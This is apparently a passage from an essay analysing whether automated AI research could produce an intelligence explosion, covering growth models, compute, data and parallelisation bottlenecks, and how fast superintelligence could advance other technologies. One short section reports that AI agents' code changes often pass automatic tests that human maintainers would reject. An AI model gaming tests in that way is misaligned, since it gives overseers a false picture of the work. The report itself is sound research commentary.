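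Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems that run on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

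This is the same series as in Chalmers's example, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord's theorem states what such a series needs. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite.
2. The gains from the successive generations add up to infinity.

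This can be proved case by case. If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never passes that sum, no matter how many generations there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, all the generations finish by some date, and together they pass every finite level.

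The total time can grow without limit even if the generations shrink toward zero length. If they take one year, then half a year, then a third, a quarter and so on, the first four take about two years and the first hundred a little over five, and the total keeps growing. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, starting from one year, the total stays under two years however many generations there are.

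However large the gains from each generation, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generations get shorter fast enough. Suppose every generation takes six months, and the first multiplies capability by ten, the second by a hundred, the third by a thousand, and so on. After two years, capability has risen ten-billion-fold, but it is still finite and will be at every later date. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, capability would reach infinity in a finite time even if each generation added only the same modest amount.

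Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving a model's first training run takes months. An AI system can, within seconds, rewrite the program that supplies its instructions and tools, but that program accounts for only a small part of its research ability, so those gains would probably run out quickly. Eth and Davidson had considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, and they also expected training time to reach a minimum.

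Solomonoff's series changes if no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast after three and three-quarter years. Every later doubling also takes 3 months, so growth from then on is very fast but only exponential, with speed multiplying by 16 each year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a related limit. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 44% a year. Adding researchers would raise the limit only if they shortened the cycle or raised the number.

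Chan and colleagues' example uses doubling time, which is different from generation time. By the end of the example, A doubles every two weeks, which is much shorter than a present-day training run. A laboratory whose generations took three months could keep up that pace only if each generation were about 64 times as good as the last. Ord's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it shows that the example would require either very large gains from each generation or much shorter generations than developers manage today.

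Estimates of r from different papers also can't be compared without checking how each paper defines it. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues and Ho and Whitfill use it for λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because both versions have their threshold at 1, and both are about 1.39 when λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. But when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, Ord's r is 1.25 and the other is 2.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

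In the standard model, anything that grows faster than exponentially must reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the particular form of the model's equation. Suppose there are A researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because a larger community helps its members a little. The growth rate then doubles as A goes from 10 to 100, and doubles again by the time A reaches 10,000. The growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is finite on every date.

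With continuous feedback, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is a rare special case. Once Ord allows for generations that take a fixed time, it becomes the normal result whenever larger A brings more than proportionally larger gains. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is faster than exponential, but it doesn't lead to a singularity even if the pattern continues forever.

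The theorem rules out only the most extreme prediction, so other alarming ones remain possible. Ord thinks that an explosion might pass through several phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth at today's rate. As AI takes over, growth speeds up until the generation time falls to some minimum. Progress then continues at a much faster exponential rate and finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Although the acceleration ends, it could cover a very large range of capabilities.

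A recursion could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. Ord observes that a plain tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers, so a government worried about a rival's recursion would still have reason to worry if the curve were only exponential.

It would also be hard to tell whether growth was faster than exponential, because the answer can depend on the scale. Chess programs improve at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the same programs improve exponentially when measured by the odds themselves, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

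METR's time horizon has a different flaw as a measure of explosive growth. An AI system that never failed at the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be less intelligent than a person in important ways, such as being unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

Ord also proves that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether progress will explode. Returns above 1 this year are some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are some evidence against it, but growth could later speed up or slow down sharply. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for first training runs and for later training by trial and feedback. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide their research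 spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, since outsiders need those figures to estimate r properly.

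## What could slow it down: compute, data, time and tasks that resist automation

The growth model treats researchers as the only input to AI research. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips and wait for training runs to finish. It would also need data to train on, and people to do whatever the AI systems couldn't. If a shortage of any of these held the work back enough, progress would fade even with r above 1.

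### Experiments need chips

An idea for training a better model is worth little until someone has tested it, and testing takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

Extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they have more time to choose experiments carefully and try ideas at small scale first. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much research the laboratory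 can do.

Suppose a laboratory gives labour (L) and compute (K) equal weight, and both start at 1. The standard formula is

research effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Now the laboratory replaces its staff with a thousand times as many AI researchers but gets no new chips. If σ is one half, research effort becomes

1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1000) ≈ 2

and even an infinite number of researchers could not push it above 2. The result is very different for other values of σ:

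| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers and the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from the wages, headcount and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline estimate is 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

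They then tried counting experiments instead of raw compute. This version assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the company's largest training run, or at least a fixed fraction of its size. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That implies extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

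The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at the largest scale costs ten times as much. Over the period of the study, wages fell as a share of research costs. If companies shifted spending to compute because it was getting cheaper, they were substituting it for labour, but if they shifted spending to experiments even as those became more expensive, they probably had no good alternative.

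When σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the same as in the simple model. When σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. When σ is exactly 1, the condition depends on the weight given to compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, r would have to be above 3, but their highest central estimate of r is 1.9.

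The evidence for either value of σ is thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 annual observations from four companies, and they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

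The compute objection depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't settle this, because it improves the experiments and the largest model in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments to large models would help much more. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but a large AI workforce could try to improve it, perhaps with very small experiments.

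### The tenth of the work that stays human

If AI makes 90% of research instant and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they could, then

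speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h at 10%, AI that works ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 5.3, and AI that works a hundred times as fast gives 9.2. Making AI even faster adds little unless people do a smaller share of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work in general and treats a task's novelty as the part that AI cannot remove.

A fixed share of 10% is a strong assumption, though, because AI keeps taking over new tasks. At AI companies, people still largely choose what to try next. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Other work has been harder to automate. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people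 can finish in hours or days.

If the human share of the work halved every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would double every year, from 10 to 20 to 40. Research would keep accelerating even though people were always a bottleneck. But if the last 2% could never be automated, the speed-up could not exceed 50. A forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, which METR's *Notes* summarise, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032, which would put the limit at 100.

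*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several sectors that use one another's discoveries. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. This counters the claim that any unautomated task must stop an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold back the rest.

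In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share is inversely proportional to the square root of the technology level, a tenfold improvement in technology would cut it from 10% to about 3% and raise Amdahl's limit on the overall speedup from 10 to about 32. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human thinking but not whether the laboratory would have enough chips.

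AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a model than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

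Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A laboratory that put a new model to work might therefore see a burst of improvements that looked like the start of an intelligence explosion, then a lull once the easy ones ran out. Progress would pick up again if a later model could make harder improvements.

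### Work that has to be done in order

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between production and research. A company can make at least twice as many goods by doubling its factories, but if it doubles its research staff it might make the same discovery twice, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

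The standard model allows for some duplicated effort but still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem. A project that needs ten two-day experiments, each depending on the result of the last, will take at least twenty days. More chips would let the laboratory run other projects at the same time, but they wouldn't shorten this one unless each chip was faster.

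Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers a laboratory can use productively at once. This limit depends on "parallelization technology", his term for anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as quickly as the research workforce grows, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

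AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read all their code and results. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many researchers can work together, but doubts the number would become unlimited. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams.

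Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to forecasts of when it will happen because they leave out a limit that hardly anyone has studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with a fixed time to work on it, and observing how large a group can get before extra agents stop helping.

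Training runs, which can take three months or more, are the longest known delay of this kind. A method that halved the compute needed for a given level of ability would let a laboratory finish in six weeks or spend the full three months on a better model, but not get the full benefit of both. Developers can also repeatedly improve an existing model after its first training run instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

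### When human examples run out

Internet text may grow too slowly to support today's rate of progress after 2028. Expert demonstrations may not fill the gap, because people may find it hard to show a system how to do something better than any person can. Genewein and colleagues think developers might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on data from its own activity, in simulations and in the real world.

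How serious the shortage would be depends on where past improvements came from. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, some of that progress will be hard to repeat, because a developer gets most of the benefit of filtering out bad text only once. Other researchers argue that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage need not stop progress.

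Training by trial and feedback suits AI research unusually well because an agent can change a training method, run it, and measure whether the resulting model improved. A recursion could therefore generate much of its own training data if it had enough chips to run the tests.

But a model trained this way gets better at passing the test, which may not be the same as doing the job. METR looked at recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A laboratory without human researchers could spend months improving its test scores with little benefit to its research.

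### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to work out whether AI already helps enough with its own development for acceleration to sustain itself. Limits on people, chips or data would each weaken some part of the feedback loop, so their method doesn't require a separate estimate of each one.

Suppose a laboratory makes its software three times as efficient, which by one estimate raises its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so achieving the next tripling equally quickly takes about three times as much research effort. To keep up that pace, the seven-point gain must therefore triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point, compounded.

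They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has contributed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, the gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of the software would raise research effort by a factor of only about 1.85. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening.

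Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their own gains, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because experiments also need compute. The staff survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model.

But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the gain per point would have risen from about 5% to about 13%, which is close to the threshold, even though the average is 9%.

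The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency rises sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9%. If efficiency rises tenfold, which is one of the paper's estimates, the threshold is about 7%, and the feedback might already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, each improvement takes more work than assumed, which would raise the threshold.

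The paper also suggests a way to estimate AI's contribution without asking staff how productive they feel. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of how much better AI is worth relative to more copies of the existing AI. Existing estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and possibly all of it, to reach the threshold. The result is only a rough guide, because no company publishes this share and the estimates rely on a 2023 study. It suggests that a laboratory could get a lot of help from AI and still be well below the threshold.

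### Whether a doubled pace means an explosion

Ramez Naam doubts that AI progress will run away. His OpenAI figures suggest that AI is learning to handle longer real tasks only slowly. If so, the share of research that only people can do may not shrink fast enough to meet Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' condition.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled might seem to refute both Naam and the calculation that put the feedback below the threshold. In fact it is compatible with both. Suppose growth in staff and chips produces one unit of progress. AI's help turns this into another half a unit, which in turn produces a quarter, and so on:

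1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Progress becomes twice as fast as it would have been without feedback, then stops accelerating. It slows down if the supply of staff and chips stops growing. For acceleration to sustain itself, each unit of progress would have to produce more than one further unit.

On this scale, where the threshold is 1, the 9% estimate corresponds to a strength of slightly under 0.6. Feedback of that strength would eventually make progress a little more than twice as fast. This is close to what METR measured, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

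The doubling is evidence against the view that AI's contribution is too small to matter. It doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up, and Anthropic's three unreleased models are too few to settle whether it will. METR expected no major bottleneck at the company over the next year, though with low confidence.

Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5, which would suggest stronger feedback. If the newer model scores less than five points higher, the doubling works out to more than 15% per point. But METR gives these answers very little weight.

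Feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could still give a country a large lead, provided it kept adding chips and people. At a strength of 0.8, progress would eventually be five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times as fast, which is the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues suppose.

### Better chips, and more of them

All the limits so far apply most strongly when the stock of chips is fixed. But AI could help design better chips or build more of them, which would give AI researchers more compute. If software progress stalled for lack of experiments, these slower changes could restart it.

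Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and about 80% for chip production alone. These are judgments supported by qualitative arguments, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers.

Extra research has a better record of improving chip design than of improving AI software, as the long run of Moore's law shows. Chip production can also grow without new ideas. If AI and robots could do most of the work of building factories, power stations and data centres, additional chips could help produce even more.

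Money links these routes. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model more capable. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up. If the software loop's strength were 0.6 and the economic loops' combined strength were 0.5, the total would exceed the threshold, though neither would alone. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth across a whole economy becomes explosive when every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

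Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Their model reached a singularity within six years. The simulation suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a lot, though the six-year figure is not a literal forecast.

However, these routes are slow. A new generation of chips needs new designs, new machines and often new factories, which take years to build. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops outside software might take five to 20 years to transform the world, compared with a few months for software.

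Local opposition can slow data centre projects further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 in America in the first three months of 2026. Economic growth might also be too slow to pay for ever-larger investments in chips.

If progress depends on hardware, a state seeking a lead has to build factories and power stations that its rivals can see, and the rivals may have years to build their own. Software recursion on existing chips could move much faster and would be much easier to hide, but it is the route most vulnerable to a shortage of experiments.

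## Whether superintelligence would advance every technology at once

Faster AI progress would add little to a state's military power unless it also led to better weapons, medicines and factories. The third premise in the case for recursion is that it would lead to these, because superintelligence would speed up every field of technology.

The argument is that research in every field takes thinking, and a system that out-thinks the experts in every field can supply it. Since its owner can copy it, different copies can work on cancer, batteries and radar at the same time. Electricity also changed most industries, but engineers had to work out each new use themselves, which a superintelligence could do as well.

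There might well be enough AI copies to work on every technology at once. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the world's working researchers at roughly ten million, while Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI's compute alone could run about twenty million AI researchers. But a copy that designs batteries uses chips that could have run a copy doing AI research, so a government in a hurry to reach the next generation of AI has a reason to postpone battery research.

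### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims: that skill at AI research carries over to other fields, that a superintelligence is skilled in all of them, and that skill quickly turns into working technology.

Skill at AI research may not carry over equally to every field, because training by trial and feedback suits AI research much better than fields such as biology, where checking an answer is slow and expensive. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will be superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. But human students learn chemistry from far fewer examples than today's models need, so better ways of learning must exist, and AIs doing AI research would presumably be looking for them.

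A superintelligence would, almost by definition, be skilled in every field, but a system can be vastly better than people at a problem and still not solve it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He also mentions chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another under gravity. If small errors in a forecast grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks. Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate.

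Most of the disagreement is about whether skill quickly turns into working technology.

### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Its illustration is the last century at ten times the speed, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The numerical case has five steps:

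1. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the compute for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
3. Within two decades, AI will probably match the total research effort of all human researchers.
4. In the ten years after that, even on conservative assumptions, AI research effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in all.
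5. A century of progress in a decade requires only about 600 times as much research effort.

The conservative assumptions are that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop, so the argument does not depend on recursion. With a strong feedback loop, AI research effort would grow about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

It may seem odd that a tenfold speed-up takes 600 times the effort. Part of the explanation is that research effort grows during an ordinary century too. At 4% a year, it multiplies by

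1.04^100 ≈ 50

over a hundred years, so a world that wants the same results in ten years has to match that growth and also make up for the lost time.

The requirement depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. In the growth model that economists apply to AI research, it is about 850-fold if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research (λ = 1), and about 25,000-fold if doubling the number raises the pace by only 41% (λ = ½). Both figures are far below ten million.

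The paper then allows a further factor of ten for experiments and equipment, which after rounding brings the requirement to 10,000-fold. The conservative forecast is still a thousand times larger than that. (A later passage gives the conservative growth as ten-billion-fold, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

That factor of ten matters more than any other number in the argument, and it is a guess. If thinking can replace experiments, even inefficiently, enough extra thinking will eventually make up for a shortage of them. But if it can't replace them at all beyond some point, ten million times as much thinking achieves hardly more than ten thousand times as much. AI researchers have the same problem when they run short of chips, but a drug company also runs short of laboratories, animals and patients.

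The paper's main reply is that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would run much better experiments. If laboratory time is scarce, it makes sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also reanalyse existing data, use simulations, and direct people or robots to run more experiments in parallel. This is a good reply for any field that wastes a lot of experiments, which is probably most of them, but it is weaker where a simulation would need data that nobody has collected.

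AlphaFold shows that AI can greatly speed up research but still depend on earlier experimental data. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of experiments. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades.

Another reply is that overall progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be right, but it wouldn't mean that every technology advances at once. A state that wants a missile shield needs progress in the technologies the shield depends on, and a century of progress in another field, such as theoretical economics, wouldn't replace it.

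### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei predicts a similar pace for biology but pays more attention to what slows research down. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He then lists what would limit this "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and hardware take their own time
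- a lack of data
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects most of these limits to constrain AI tightly at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He guesses that with AI, biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that about one major discovery a year may drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. If Amodei reads this history correctly, the delay came from the lack of an idea, and many very clever AI systems might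 have had that idea much sooner.

He is very sceptical, however, that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. As in AI research, extra copies of an AI don't shorten work that has to be done in order. A year has room for about 50,000 ten-minute software tests run one after another, but only 52 week-long cell cultures, four three-month animal studies, or half of a two-year clinical trial.

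A participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he hopes better cell models, animal models or simulations will reduce the need for repeated human trials. Researchers could check a simulation against thousands of past trials, but they would probably still want a human trial for a new kind of drug.

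The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the delay before a technology has broad effects comes after its invention. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing a method, developing products that use it, adopting those products, and spreading them through society. The later stages are limited by how fast people and institutions change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. By August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

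Developing a product can also be slow. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last without endangering people. Much useful knowledge is also tacit (known but not written down), so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

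Test results can also be misleading. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it could flag cases that doctors already suspected.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that companies don't always respect these speed limits. Its example is a very influential website that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The incident shows that a company may skip testing when it risks little more than embarrassment. It is weaker evidence about drugs and missile interceptors, because regulators and armies insist on tests.

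In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis holds even if AI improves itself. If they are right, a recursion could succeed completely and still change the economy slowly. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and many of the delays they describe occur because independent people and firms have to change their habits. A government can order its army to adopt a weapon, and in wartime it may also waive safety rules. Ukraine went from buying hobby drones in 2022 to making more than a million drones a year by 2024.

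### An exploit, a drug and a missile shield

How much time extra intelligence saves depends on which stage of the work takes longest. In rough terms, three very different technologies go through these stages:

| Stage | Software exploit | New drug | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Find a flaw in a program | Find a molecule that affects a disease | Design sensors, interceptors and software |
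| Test | Minutes or hours, on a copy of the program | Years, in cells, animals and people | Years, in simulations and test flights |
| Production | Copy a file | Set up a manufacturing plant | Build radars, satellites and many interceptors |
| Use | Reach a target that still has the flaw | Doctors prescribe it | Crews keep it ready for an attack that may never come |
| Where intelligence saves most time | Almost everywhere | The idea and the choice of what to test | Design and software |

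An exploit is software that takes advantage of a flaw in another program. Finding the flaw mostly requires reading and reasoning about code, and the attacker can test the exploit in private. Delays come when the attacker tries to use the exploit, because they may not know which version of the program the target runs and may have to wait for a way in. Meanwhile, defenders with capable AI can find and repair the same flaw. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in digital fields like this.

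The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists the obstacles between a new AI capability and its economic effects, including the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation, though an attacker can ignore most of these.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. AI that made discovery instant would shorten the process from ten years to six. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and approval took most of a year, so instant design would have saved only those few days. However, the quick design depended on decades of mRNA research, which Amodei cites as an example of work that a lack of scientific support held back for years. AI might have saved far more time on that research.

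Better drugs could also shorten the trials. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so it takes a huge trial to show it works. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Amodei says regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine, and he expects about a year from start to finish for drugs that work very well. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia within ten years still takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

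After a drug is approved, it still has to be made, shipped and administered. Chan and colleagues contrast vaccines, which health workers have to give to one person at a time, with viruses, which copy themselves and spread without help. A harmful biological technology could therefore skip the slow stages a medicine has to go through.

Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible superweapons includes a missile defence that could stop a rival from striking back. The United States decided in 2002 to deploy its present defence against long-range missiles. That system has a few dozen interceptors, which have hit their targets in only a little over half of the tests.

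A shield against a major nuclear power would have to be enormously better. Suppose the enemy can launch 1,000 warheads and the defender wants a 90% chance of stopping them all. Each warhead can then have only about a one in 10,000 chance of getting through, since

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

If the defender fires two interceptors at every warhead and their failures are independent, each interceptor needs to work only 99% of the time. But that takes 2,000 interceptors, and engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident of a 99% success rate.

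A superintelligence could replace many tests of missile interceptors with simulations. But the simulations would have to include the enemy's secret decoys, and if one decoy fools both interceptors fired at the same warhead, their failures are no longer independent. The defender would also have to build thousands of interceptors while the enemy built more missiles. AI could improve the software on existing radars much sooner, for example by making it better at telling warheads from decoys.

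*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once robots can do almost all skilled manual work, they can build factories that make more robots, and industrial output might double every few years or even months. But people have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so growth would start relatively gradually.

According to the paper, robots should become cheaper as production grows, as solar panels have. Since 1976, panels have become more than 200 times cheaper while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, which means the price fell about 27% with each doubling of capacity. Much of what manufacturers learned about cutting costs came from making panels, so AI could probably speed up this learning but not do all of it in advance.

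### Where AI has advanced so far

The most dramatic claims are in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

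Some of these results have been checked more rigorously than others. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof is very unlikely to contain a faulty step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that the company said the results without such proofs could contain errors. AI has probably become very good at original mathematics, but the most famous results should be treated as claims until independent mathematicians confirm them, which may take a while with hundreds of manuscripts arriving at once.

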